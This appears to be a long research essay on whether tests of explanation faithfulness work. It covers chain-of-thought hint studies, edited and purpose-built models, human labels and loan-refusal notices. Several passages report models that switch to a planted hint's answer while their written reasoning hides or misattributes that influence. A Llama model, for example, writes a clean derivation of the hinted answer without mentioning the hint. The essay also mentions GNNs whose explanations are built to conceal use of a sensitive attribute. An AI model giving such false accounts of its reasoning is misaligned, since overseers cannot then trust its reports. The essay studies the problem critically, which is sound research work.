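Average scores can also hide disagreements about individual explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests to explanations from four models for about 310 commonsense questions. The tests gave opposite verdicts on 36% of the explanations from one model and 54% from another. The average across the four models was 48%, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. One test was more lenient, but that can't explain all the disagreements. For Llama-70B, 131 explanations passed only the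 more lenient test, but 37 passed only the stricter one.

### Three ways to read the same reasoning

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, removed two sources of disagreement by holding the models' reasoning fixed. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 difficult questions with five kinds of planted hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint:

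- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", counted 74.4% of the chains as faithful.
- A pipeline that used the same patterns, and sent the remaining chains to a panel of three language models, counted 82.6%.
- Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer and counted 69.7%.

The first figure is doubtful because the scores Young lists for the patterns on each kind of hint average about 82%. The figures for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent, and most of Young's analysis compares those two.

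They disagreed most about sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. The pipeline passed 97.3% of these chains and Sonnet 53.9%. Young measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of the chains. Given their pass rates, they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance, so κ was only 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. For hints involving a grader, κ was 0.42.

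On these hints, Sonnet behaved almost exactly like a stricter version of the pipeline, even though a κ of 0.06 makes their verdicts sound almost unrelated. The pipeline passed all but two of the 1,097 chains that Sonnet passed, and it also passed 883 that Sonnet failed.

In Young's example of a disagreement, a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The pipeline passes this chain because its patterns match the mention of the professor, but Sonnet fails it because the model credits its own analysis. Young calls the pipeline's standard "mention" and Sonnet's "dependence". For hints in the question's metadata, Sonnet was often more lenient than the pipeline, since it accepted vague phrases such as "expected format" as references to the hint. It passed 297 chains that the pipeline failed and failed 151 that the pipeline passed, so the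 disagreement can't come only from one being stricter than the other.

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings were still broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but 12 models are too few to measure the similarity precisely, and the confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 0.90.

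Comparisons between studies are even riskier. Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young's classifiers put the figure at 94.8% and 74.8%. But Chen and colleagues used different prompts and another version of the model, so the explanations being judged were different too. Young recommends applying at least two classifiers and reporting the range. That seems right, and the Sonnet judgments cost only $48.99.

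### Training for one test

If two tests measure the same thing, training a model to do better on one should improve its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues tried this with three models of four to eight billion parameters in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). They had each model write several chains of thought per question and scored the chains with one test. Then they trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They left out hint tests because of Young's results.

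Training for one of the four tests that damage the chain improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the tests had nothing in common, we might expect about 36. The rewording test differed from the other three. Its score improved in 19 of 36 cases when Sun and colleagues trained for another damage test, compared with 28 of 36 for the test that cuts the chain short. Training on added mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model scores better on the rewording test by keeping its answer and on the other three by changing it, which would also explain the opposed scores in Parcalabescu and Frank's results.

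The unlearning test changes the model's weights instead of its text, but it had more in common with the other tests than that difference suggests. Training on it improved scores on the damage tests and CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 cases. Training on the damage tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases.

These gains were small, averaging 0.013 or 0.020 depending on the training method, and they needn't come from greater faithfulness. On the science questions, the models also became more accurate in every case, by an average of six to eight percentage points. A model that is better at the task may write clearer chains and so score higher on several tests at once. But better accuracy can't explain all the gains, because on the logic questions accuracy barely changed on average and most test scores still improved. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the shared gains to chains that fit their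 final answers better, which is a form of self-consistency.

### Could one of the tests be right?

Tests can disagree about an objective property, so their disagreement doesn't show that faithfulness isn't one. Young argues that single published scores imply that faithfulness is "an objective, measurable property of a model", and presents the disagreement as evidence that it isn't. But if Sonnet had judged every chain correctly, the pipeline would have made 883 mistakes in one direction on the sycophancy hints, and Young would have found exactly the same rates, κ and changes in ranking.

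Young's examples provide a better argument, since they suggest that the classifiers measure different properties. But whether a chain mentions a professor is objective, and whether it gives the professor's opinion as a reason usually is too. Calling both properties "faithful" doesn't make either one a matter of taste, though people who do so should say which one they mean.

Sonnet's standard is also closer to the definition of faithfulness than the pipeline's. Every chain in the study came from a model that had switched to the hinted answer, so the hint probably influenced it. A chain that mentions the professor and then credits independent analysis is therefore probably a false account of how the model reached its answer, and only Sonnet's standard counts it as unfaithful. That is a reason to prefer the standard, but not to trust every verdict Sonnet gave. Young had no human labels to check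 the verdicts against, and Zaman and Srivastava's judge missed most of the real mentions of a hint.

Barr and colleagues compared tests using a simple model whose correct attributions they could calculate. They made the explanations steadily worse by shuffling a growing share of those attributions among the examples. Only the scores from the test that alters features in order of importance worsened steadily, as they should have. The noise test's scores went up and down, and those from the test that favors typical explanations barely changed until more than half of the attributions had been shuffled.

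A majority vote among tests wouldn't reliably show whether an explanation is faithful. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026) describes graph neural networks that produce explanations unrelated to how they reach their answers, sometimes because an attacker wants to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. Most existing tests can miss these explanations. The paper introduces a test that reliably marks them as unfaithful, but a majority vote could overrule that result.

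## Can the tests themselves be tested?

When two tests disagree about an explanation, we could try both on explanations whose faithfulness we already know and keep the one that makes fewer mistakes. But if we had a reliable way to tell which explanations are faithful, we could use that instead of the tests. And if we used a third test to tell, we would have to check that one too.

Chan and colleagues compared six tests for attributions and described a paradox in which nobody can guarantee that one explanation is more faithful than another while people still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Wang and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that chains of thought have no gold metric either, so the existing metrics serve only as proxies.

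Other fields routinely avoid this kind of regress. Doctors can check a cheap blood test on patients who have had a biopsy, then use it on patients who haven't. This works because the biopsy shows independently who has the disease, and the two groups of patients are similar enough. Researchers who want to check faithfulness tests also need cases where the answer is known independently, and they have tried several ways of getting them.

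### Random explanations

Chan and colleagues define the diagnosticity of a test F as

D(F) = P(F scores *u* above *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v*).

They estimated it by pairing real attributions (*u*) with random scores (*v*). The random scores don't depend on the model, so *u* should nearly always be better.

It may occasionally be worse. If this happens in a share ε of the pairs, the measured rate is

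(1 − ε) × D(F) + ε × (how often F scores *u* higher when *v* is really better).

Since both rates lie between 0 and 1, the measured rate can be off by at most ε. For example, if a test judges 80% of all pairs correctly and 5% of the pairs are the wrong way round, the measured rate is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. Chan and colleagues have good reasons to expect a small ε, but they can't measure it.

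They also counted how many times each test has to run the model, since a slow test is hard to use on every explanation:

| Test | Diagnosticity (BERT) | Diagnosticity (simpler network) | Average runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of importance with confidence as words are added back | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
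| Correlation of importance with the effect of deleting each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Does deleting the top word change the answer? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best and take fairly little computation. But three quarters isn't impressive when the alternative is random noise. People choosing between LIME and integrated gradients need a test that can detect much smaller differences, and these figures don't show whether either metric can.

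A test could also do well here without measuring faithfulness. Attributions for an accurate sentiment model usually give higher scores to emotional words, and random numbers don't. A test that only checked the top words against a list of emotional words would probably separate the two very well without ever running the model. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had a different advantage, because they work by deleting words, and so did the methods that produced a third of the real attributions.

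The results may not carry over to other settings either, since comprehensiveness did worse than guessing when Zhao and Aletras measured its diagnosticity with partly different data.

### Edited models

Random text is no use as an unfaithful written explanation, because it isn't an explanation of anything. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edit the facts that a model works from. Suppose we ask, "Is Paris the capital of France?" We edit one copy of the model so that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy so that London is. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons:

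- "No, because Berlin is the capital of France."
- "No, because London is the capital of France."

Each explanation is faithful to one copy and unfaithful to the other. We can therefore use a faithfulness test to score both explanations against the Berlin copy and see whether the Berlin explanation scores higher. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of successes causal diagnosticity.

They built four tasks on this idea:

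- *Fact-checking* uses questions like the one about Paris. For "Is Rihanna a singer?", one copy has her as a researcher and the other as a lawyer.
- *Analogies* ask the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". It can get to France because Paris is the capital or merely because Paris is a city there. One copy has altered capitals, so only the second route should work.
- *Counting* asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2, and it stays 2 if an edit turns countertops into fruit and grapes into furniture.
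- *Multi-hop reasoning* uses 200 questions that require several facts, one of which differs between the copies.

Zaman and Srivastava mostly edited the models by putting the new facts in the prompt, and they supplied the explanations themselves instead of letting the models write them. These are the results for tests of chains of thought, where guessing would give about 0.5:

| Test | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Analogies: Qwen | Analogies: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Multi-hop: Qwen | Multi-hop: Gemma |
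|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.300 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Add a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Reword it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318 | 0.939 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

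Rewording was the most dependable test. It scored above 0.5 by a small but statistically significant margin in five of the eight cases. No test scored statistically significantly above 0.5 on multi-hop reasoning.

The dots test illustrates the trouble with a universal test. On fact-checking, it scored the right explanation higher 82% of the time for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma. Someone who had checked it only on Qwen would have recommended it, but on Gemma its verdicts would have been more accurate if reversed. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that the damaged chains are unfamiliar inputs and that the two models respond to them differently. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make chains more faithful, uses the dots and truncation tests as its main measures and cites Zaman and Srivastava as evidence that these tests are reliable. The fact-checking scores in the table support that choice for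 Qwen but not for Gemma.

#### Did the edits work?

The method depends on the edits working, so Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other copy's. On fact-checking, it nearly always did, so failed edits are unlikely to explain the gap between Qwen and Gemma. On the analogies, it did so less than 50% of the time. The researchers think those edits conflicted with facts the models had learned too well.

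The highest score in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.939, comes from the analogies. If the edits failed, we don't know which explanation was faithful, so 0.939 could be a very good result or a very bad one. But surprise is only an indirect check on whether the edits worked. Even after a successful edit, a model might assign a higher probability to a sentence about the true capital, because its training data contained many such sentences.

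They also tried editing the weights instead of the prompt on three of the tasks, leaving out multi-hop reasoning because its edits didn't fit the method. On each task, the scores from the two kinds of editing had a correlation of at least 0.90. But some tests scored close to zero with both kinds, which would produce a high correlation even if the remaining tests came out in a different order.

#### Ties

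The tests that scored near zero give an explanation only a pass or a fail. The inserted-word test scored 0.000 on every task, and simulatability never scored above 0.077. Zaman and Srivastava also compared two versions of the truncation test with Qwen on fact-checking. The version that checks whether the answer changes scored 0.030, while the version that measures the change in the answer's probability scored 0.752.

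The pass-or-fail tests probably score this low mostly because of ties, as Chan and colleagues' top-word test did, rather than because they usually favor the unfaithful explanation. The formula gives no credit when both explanations pass or both fail. A test that tossed a fair coin for each explanation would score only 0.25, the chance of passing the faithful one and failing the other.

We could give half credit for a tie:

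adjusted score = share of wins + ½ × share of ties

Suppose the truncation test won 3% of the comparisons, lost 2% and tied the other 95%. Its published score would be 0.030, but its adjusted score would be 0.505, about the same as guessing. The split between losses and ties is invented, since the published score doesn't distinguish them. A test that nearly always ties is of little use for comparing explanations, which is a good reason to use continuous scores. But a published score of 0.030 doesn't mean that the pass-or-fail version is wrong 97% of the time.

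### Models built to reason in a known way

Researchers can also build a dataset that lets them know in advance what a model will use, instead of editing an existing model. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) gave film reviews random labels, so that nothing in the original text could predict the labels. They then added a word such as "excellent" to reviews labeled positive and a word such as "terrible" to those labeled negative. A model that does well on these reviews must be using the added words, so a faithful attribution should rank them at the top.

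LIME did so every time. When the clue was a whole sentence, such as "I like this movie", no method averaged above 0.72, where 1 means that all the planted words were at the top. When Zhou and Shah hid the clue in common words, for example by changing every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" for one label and "a" for the other, the best result was 0.65.

We can't be sure that the attributions were wrong in these harder cases. A model could recognize "I like this movie" by the word "like" alone. An attribution that correctly gave "like" all the credit might then score as low as 0.25, because it wouldn't necessarily rank the other three words highly. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) points out that knowing which features matter in the data isn't the same as knowing which ones the model uses.

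Planted clues can still reveal possible problems with a metric. On an ordinary sentiment model, gradients scored only 0.327 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.682 for LIME. But they were nearly as good as LIME at finding planted sentences, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.72. Comprehensiveness may underrate gradients, or gradients may work better on models trained with planted clues. Zhou and Shah suspect a mismatch between what the metric calculates and what they planted.

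#### Decision trees

We don't have to guess what a decision tree uses. It reaches its output by a series of yes-or-no questions, and we can read off every question it asked. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. Each question was about a single pixel, so they explained each output by the pixels that the tree had checked. They reasoned that a perfect explanation should get perfect scores, and tried four metrics:

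| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for real use. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the explanations weren't perfect in the sense that the metrics require. The tree's path shows which pixels the tree checked but not how much each one mattered. The researchers chose the importance scores themselves, using a standard measure of how well each question had sorted the training images, but a question can sort those images well and make no difference to the output for this image. We also shouldn't expect an AOPC of 1, since the best possible order of deletion for the film program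 reached only 0.45.

The fall from 0.79 to 0.30 is harder to explain away, since the researchers obtained the importance scores in the same way for both backgrounds. They attribute the worse results to blacking out pixels, which hardly changes a black background but produces an unfamiliar image when the background is textured.

#### Known circuits

Transformers are more realistic test cases because today's language models are built on them. A tool called Tracr translates a short program into a transformer, so we know exactly which algorithm it runs. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object that these transformers are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they never store several features in the same space, which trained networks seem to do.

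Gupta and colleagues therefore train ordinary-looking transformers to imitate a known program. They swap activity between runs, as Méloux and colleagues did, and penalize the network if its output differs from the program's after the same swap. An earlier version of this training allowed parts of the network with no counterpart in the program to contribute to the output, so Gupta and colleagues also swap the activity of those parts and penalize the network if the output changes. InterpBench contains 86 of these small models.

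So far the models have been used to compare methods for finding circuits, and the comparison clearly separated two methods that earlier work had struggled to tell apart. The models would also suit checking faithfulness tests. We could describe the true circuit and several false ones, and see which descriptions each test passes.

However, the training rewards the network for responding correctly to swapped activity, so the true circuit should pass a test that swaps activity almost by construction. It might fail a test that sets activity to zero, because parts outside the circuit can still add a constant amount to the output, as Gupta and colleagues note. The zeroing test would then be scored as wrong on the benchmark, although the two tests only disagree about what belongs in the circuit, as they did for the compiled model that Miller and colleagues discuss.

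#### From known models to ordinary ones

One clear mistake on a model whose workings are known is enough to show that a test isn't universally valid, however artificial the model is. Success on such models proves much less, because a test could give correct results for all 86 InterpBench models and still fail on a language model with billions of weights.

To trust the test on the language model, we must assume that the two kinds of model are alike in whatever ways affect the test. Gupta and colleagues give some evidence that they are. When they removed parts of their networks, accuracy changed in a pattern closer to that of ordinarily trained transformers than it did in Tracr's models. But those ordinary transformers were performing the same tiny tasks. Zhou and Shah add that planted clues can test only the kinds of reasoning that researchers know how to plant.

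### Human labels

People can't see how a model reached its answer, but they may be able to see when its written reasoning doesn't lead to that answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps and arguments that consider only evidence for the chosen answer. Two specialists labeled more than 1,000 chains of reasoning from four models and marked over 300 as unfaithful.

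Shen and colleagues then scored eleven automatic detectors against the labels. Language models used as judges did best, but we should expect this whether or not the labels are right, because the models are given the same text as the specialists and use similar signs.

The specialists' agreement was high (κ between 0.81 and 0.97), but Shen and colleagues report this for the final labels, after the two specialists had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Even high agreement wouldn't show that they were right. A model can do a step internally without writing it down, so a chain that skips a step may still be an accurate outline of how the model reached its answer.

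*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* examines what the detectors pick up in this benchmark. It uses a statistic called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful chain looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the results for 633 chains:

| Detector | All chains | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
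| Suspect every wrong answer | 0.70 | | |
| Remove steps and see whether the answer becomes less likely | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Language model as judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Checking whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful explanations better than any purpose-built metric did, and only the judge did better than this check. Among the wrong answers, which have most of the unfaithful labels, no metric was detectably better than guessing.

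The test that removes steps was worse than guessing, so it tended to rate chains as faithful when the specialists had not. Either the test or the specialists' labels could be wrong. A known weakness of the test is that a model that really solved a problem can recover a missing step. But the paper acknowledges that the specialists may have known which answers were wrong and judged those chains more harshly. The labels have also changed, and the share of unfaithful chains with wrong answers rose from 52% in an earlier version of the data to 69% in the version behind this table.

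The paper also describes a chain of thought that human readers could hardly label correctly. A Llama model answered E to a math problem. When the question included a hint that the answer was B, the model wrote a tidy derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. Nothing in the text suggests that the hint influenced the answer. We suspect it did only because we know the model answered E without it.

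Labels based on such experiments don't depend on anyone's impression of the text. The paper compared chains that didn't mention a hint that had changed the model's answer from wrong to right with chains from problems the model had solved unaided. The step-removal test did badly again, with an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. But this comparison was unfavorable to the test, because a model that can solve a problem unaided is especially likely to recover a missing step.

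Human labels seem most trustworthy for plain contradictions, such as when a chain of thought calculates 12 but the final answer is 15. They are least trustworthy for fluent, coherent reasoning, where people most need a test.

### Standards that need no answer key

Researchers can also look for faults in a metric without knowing which explanations are faithful. One way is to find the explanation with the best possible score and see whether it is any good. Zhou and Shah say that an explanation *e*\* solves a metric *m* for an input *x* if

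*m*(*x*, *e*\*) ≥ *m*(*x*, *e*) for every possible explanation *e*.

Zhou and Shah searched for the rankings of words that maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Their rankings averaged 0.720 on this measure, compared with 0.649 for LIME's, and the search took slightly less time than LIME. The rankings also did well on other tests, although Zhou and Shah had worried that they would only exploit quirks of the metric. The model changed its answer after losing 25% of the words under the search's rankings, compared with 28% under LIME's, and the search found every planted word in the easiest of the planted-clue tasks.

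The same approach exposed a flaw in a metric that measures whether the model's confidence rises steadily as words are put back in order of importance. Random rankings scored 0.60, and none of the real methods scored above 0.52. This shows that something is wrong with the metric, even if we don't know which real method is the most faithful. Zhou and Shah traced the problem to the metric's definition.

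But a metric can pass such a check and still be wrong. Zhou and Shah show that it is easy to design a metric that favors a chosen method. For example, if we score every explanation by its closeness to LIME's, LIME will always score highest. They prefer to measure whether explanations help people do something useful, such as finding a model's flaws. This avoids the problem, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights were useful and completely unfaithful.

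#### Reliability

Hedström and colleagues check whether a metric behaves consistently. They add noise to the image or to the network's weights. If the noise is too slight to change the prediction, the metric's scores should stay about the same. If it is strong enough to change the prediction, the scores should get worse. Their overall measure is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1, shown here for two faithfulness metrics when the noise was in the weights:

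| | Deletion curve | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slight noise: similarity of the scores | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Slight noise: same ranking of methods | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Strong noise: difference in the scores | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Strong noise: how often the scores get worse | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| **Average** | **0.77** | **0.49** |

The low figure of 0.33 is a good reason to distrust faithfulness correlation. If slight noise changes which explanation method ranks first, a single ranking isn't very reliable.

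The measure's use of *p*-values is also questionable. It calculates the similarity of the scores as an average *p*-value, and *p*-values average about 0.5 when two sets of scores differ only by chance. A perfectly good metric could therefore get 0.5 in the first row, as both metrics did.

Requiring scores to worsen after strong noise is a bigger problem, because a method can explain a scrambled network accurately. Gradients correctly describe how the output responds to slight changes in the input, whatever the weights are. A perfect test of whether they do so would give the same score before and after the scrambling, and Hedström and colleagues would penalize it for that.

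They say that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid, meaning it may not measure what people want it to measure. In their results, for example, a test of whether explanations stay stable under small changes to the input averaged 0.61 on their reliability measure, while faithfulness correlation averaged 0.48. Anyone who chose by reliability alone would prefer the stability test, even though a faithful explanation can change when the input barely changes.

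### How other sciences managed

Psychologists have no answer key for traits such as anxiety either. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several very different methods, and comparing the results. Two measures of the same trait should agree even if one is a questionnaire and the other is a friend's rating, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree with each other more than either agrees with measures of other traits. Otherwise, two questionnaires may agree only because the same people tick "yes" to everything.

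Faithfulness tests do poorly by this standard. Tests that work in similar ways tend to agree, but Campbell and Fiske would attribute that to the shared method. In the benchmark of human labels, the step-removal test and the specialists used very different methods and tended to disagree. The correctness of the answer also predicted the specialists' labels better than any purpose-built metric did, so the labels may partly measure accuracy, which is a different trait.

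The history of the thermometer is more encouraging. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, we would have to plot its volume against temperature, which already requires a thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists got around this. They started with the feeling of hot and cold and built simple instruments that mostly agreed with it. They then trusted the instruments over the feeling where the two conflicted, as when lukewarm water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other. Next they looked for events that always happen at the same temperature, and found that the steam above boiling water had a steadier temperature than the water itself.

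Scientists still had to choose which fluid to use in thermometers. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. Regnault could therefore prefer air without knowing the true temperature. Thermodynamics did not supply a theory of what the instruments were measuring until later.

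Researchers can already apply Regnault's requirement to faithfulness tests. Deletion tests that differ only in what replaces the deleted pixels should agree, just as thermometers that differ only in their glass should. Hedström and colleagues note that changing the replacement can change which explanation method ranks first. Rong and colleagues made their deletion test more consistent by choosing a replacement that made two orders of removal agree. Models with known reasoning, such as those in InterpBench, could serve as fixed points because anyone can download them and get the same results.

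Faithfulness tests have a much worse starting point than thermometers did, however. Our sense of hot and cold is crude but responds to temperature, whereas our sense that an explanation is right responds to plausibility, so people who correct their tests to fit it may make them less accurate. Fixed points also helped with thermometers because the same thermometer responds to heat in the same way in steam and in a patient's mouth. The dots test responded differently even to Qwen and Gemma, two language models of similar size.

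Regnault could also put two thermometers in the same bath and wait until both were as hot as the water, so he knew they should give the same reading. But when two faithfulness tests give different scores to the same explanation, one may be faulty, or they may be measuring different things.

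## Is faithfulness one property or several?

Faithfulness tests may disagree because they measure different properties, just as two people can correctly give different distances between the same cities if one measures by road and the other in a straight line. If so, researchers have found no universal test partly because nobody has fully defined what such a test should measure. Shanklin and colleagues defend a version of this view.

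### Three choices in a metric

They describe a metric as a combination of three choices, which they call a specification:

- The *comparisons* are the altered inputs on which testers run the model, such as our film review without "moving".
- The *assessment rule* turns the model's scores for the original and altered inputs into a mark for the explanation.
- The *aggregation* combines the marks from all the comparisons into one number, usually by averaging.

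For an explanation *e* of the model's score *s* on an input *x*, this gives

faithfulness = A over all comparisons *x′* of ℓ(*s*(*x*), *s*(*x′*), *e*)

where ℓ is the assessment rule and A is the aggregation. To get the comprehensiveness of the rationale "moving", we make one comparison, with the review that lacks "moving", and the rule *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x′*) gives 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. AOPC uses the same rule but averages it over a series of longer and longer deletions.

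Infidelity instead measures the squared error in the drops that an attribution predicts. Suppose we delete "great", "wonderful" and "moving" one at a time. The Shapley values predict drops of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, but the actual drops are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the average squared error is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.06. The Shapley values are correct, but infidelity penalizes them because they don't measure the effect of deleting a single word.

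Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight metrics in this form, making sure that each still ranked explanations exactly as the original did. The metrics fell into three groups:

| Group | What should happen if the explanation is faithful | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attributions predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the chosen features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features |
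| Retained support and invariance | The chosen features support a high score alone, or disturbing the others changes nothing | Sufficiency, insertion curve, prediction gap on unimportant features |

### Why the metrics differ

Researchers who study measurement in the social sciences have long had to decide how to interpret conflicting measures. Shanklin and colleagues borrow three possible interpretations from them.

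People may have rival concepts of faithfulness. Two people can agree on every fact about a hiring process and still disagree about whether it was fair, because they have different ideas of fairness. Similarly, one person might call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, while another might care only about how the model's outputs change.

People may also share a concept of faithfulness but need different specifications of it. A doctor and a lender could agree that a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but need it to be accurate about different things.

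Finally, the metrics may be different measures of one fully specified quantity, just as two thermometers in the same bath measure one temperature. Any disagreement between the metrics would then be measurement error, which researchers could look for by comparing their results.

Shanklin and colleagues think that different specifications best explain why the eight metrics disagree. Measurement error can't be the whole explanation, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree about the film program even though we can calculate both exactly. They also reject rival concepts of faithfulness as the cause, arguing that all eight metrics use the model's scores to evaluate explanations and differ only in what an explanation is taken to claim. They acknowledge that some choices, such as what to replace a deleted feature with, could belong to either the specification or the measurement.

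### Accurate about what?

They also give an argument that doesn't depend on the eight metrics:

1. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy.
2. We can judge accuracy only against a definite claim.
3. An attribution or a rationale doesn't determine which claim it makes.
4. So the demand for faithfulness doesn't tell us what to test until someone supplies the claim, which depends on what the explanation is for.

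The third premise is convincing for rationales. If we highlight "great" and "moving" in the film review, we might mean that the two words are enough for a score of 1.0, which is true. We might mean that the score would fall to zero without them, which is false because the review also contains "wonderful". Or we might mean that the program found them and never checked for "wonderful", which is true of version A and false of version B. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list eight claims that a highlight could express, including that the words support the decision and that they contain all the information behind it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) similarly treats the evidence in an explanation as meaningless until someone interprets it.

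Shapley values have an exact mathematical definition, so the numbers themselves need no interpretation. But a lender who cites the features with the largest values as the "principal reasons" for refusing a loan is making a further claim, which the definition doesn't cover.

The argument is weaker for written explanations, because one such as "The program added 0.4 because the review contains 'moving'" makes a fairly clear claim. The first premise is also less secure for chains of thought, because some researchers require not only accuracy but also that the answer depend on the written reasoning. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

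If the argument is right, people choose the claim, but its truth still depends on the model. A universal test would then need the claim as an input, along with the model and the explanation.

### A refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply their view to the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing which reasons these notices give. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the applicant's factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

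The scores are log-odds of default, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the application.

The joint effect of 4 appears only when the second of its two factors arrives. Each factor is second in half of all orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 2:

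| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would therefore name late payments and recent inquiries. But correcting either of the joint factors would help the applicant more than correcting either named one. If her log-odds were 3.5 above the cutoff, reducing her use of credit would be enough for approval, while fixing her late payments wouldn't. If the lender had the wrong figure for her use of credit, the notice would also give her no reason to check it.

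Ranking factors by the last column doesn't always produce the most helpful notice either. A notice based on that ranking would name the two joint factors, but correcting both would lower the log-odds by only 4, since correcting one already removes the whole joint effect. Correcting late payments and inquiries would lower them by 5.5, and correcting late payments and one of the joint factors would lower them by 7. The most helpful notice therefore depends on how many factors the applicant can change.

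Shanklin and colleagues point out another problem with the last column. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are bad, improving one alone doesn't remove the penalty, so neither factor gets any credit. "Great" and "wonderful" have the same problem in the film program.

#### What the setting decides

They conclude that the legal setting justifies some choices and leaves others open. The setting supports using a reference profile that only just qualifies for a loan, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and should help her see where she fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, although the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a stronger one that was at the favorable 75th percentile on every measure.

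The official guidance supports this conclusion less firmly than the notice's purpose does. The guidance gives two example methods. One compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, and the other compares her with the average of all applicants.

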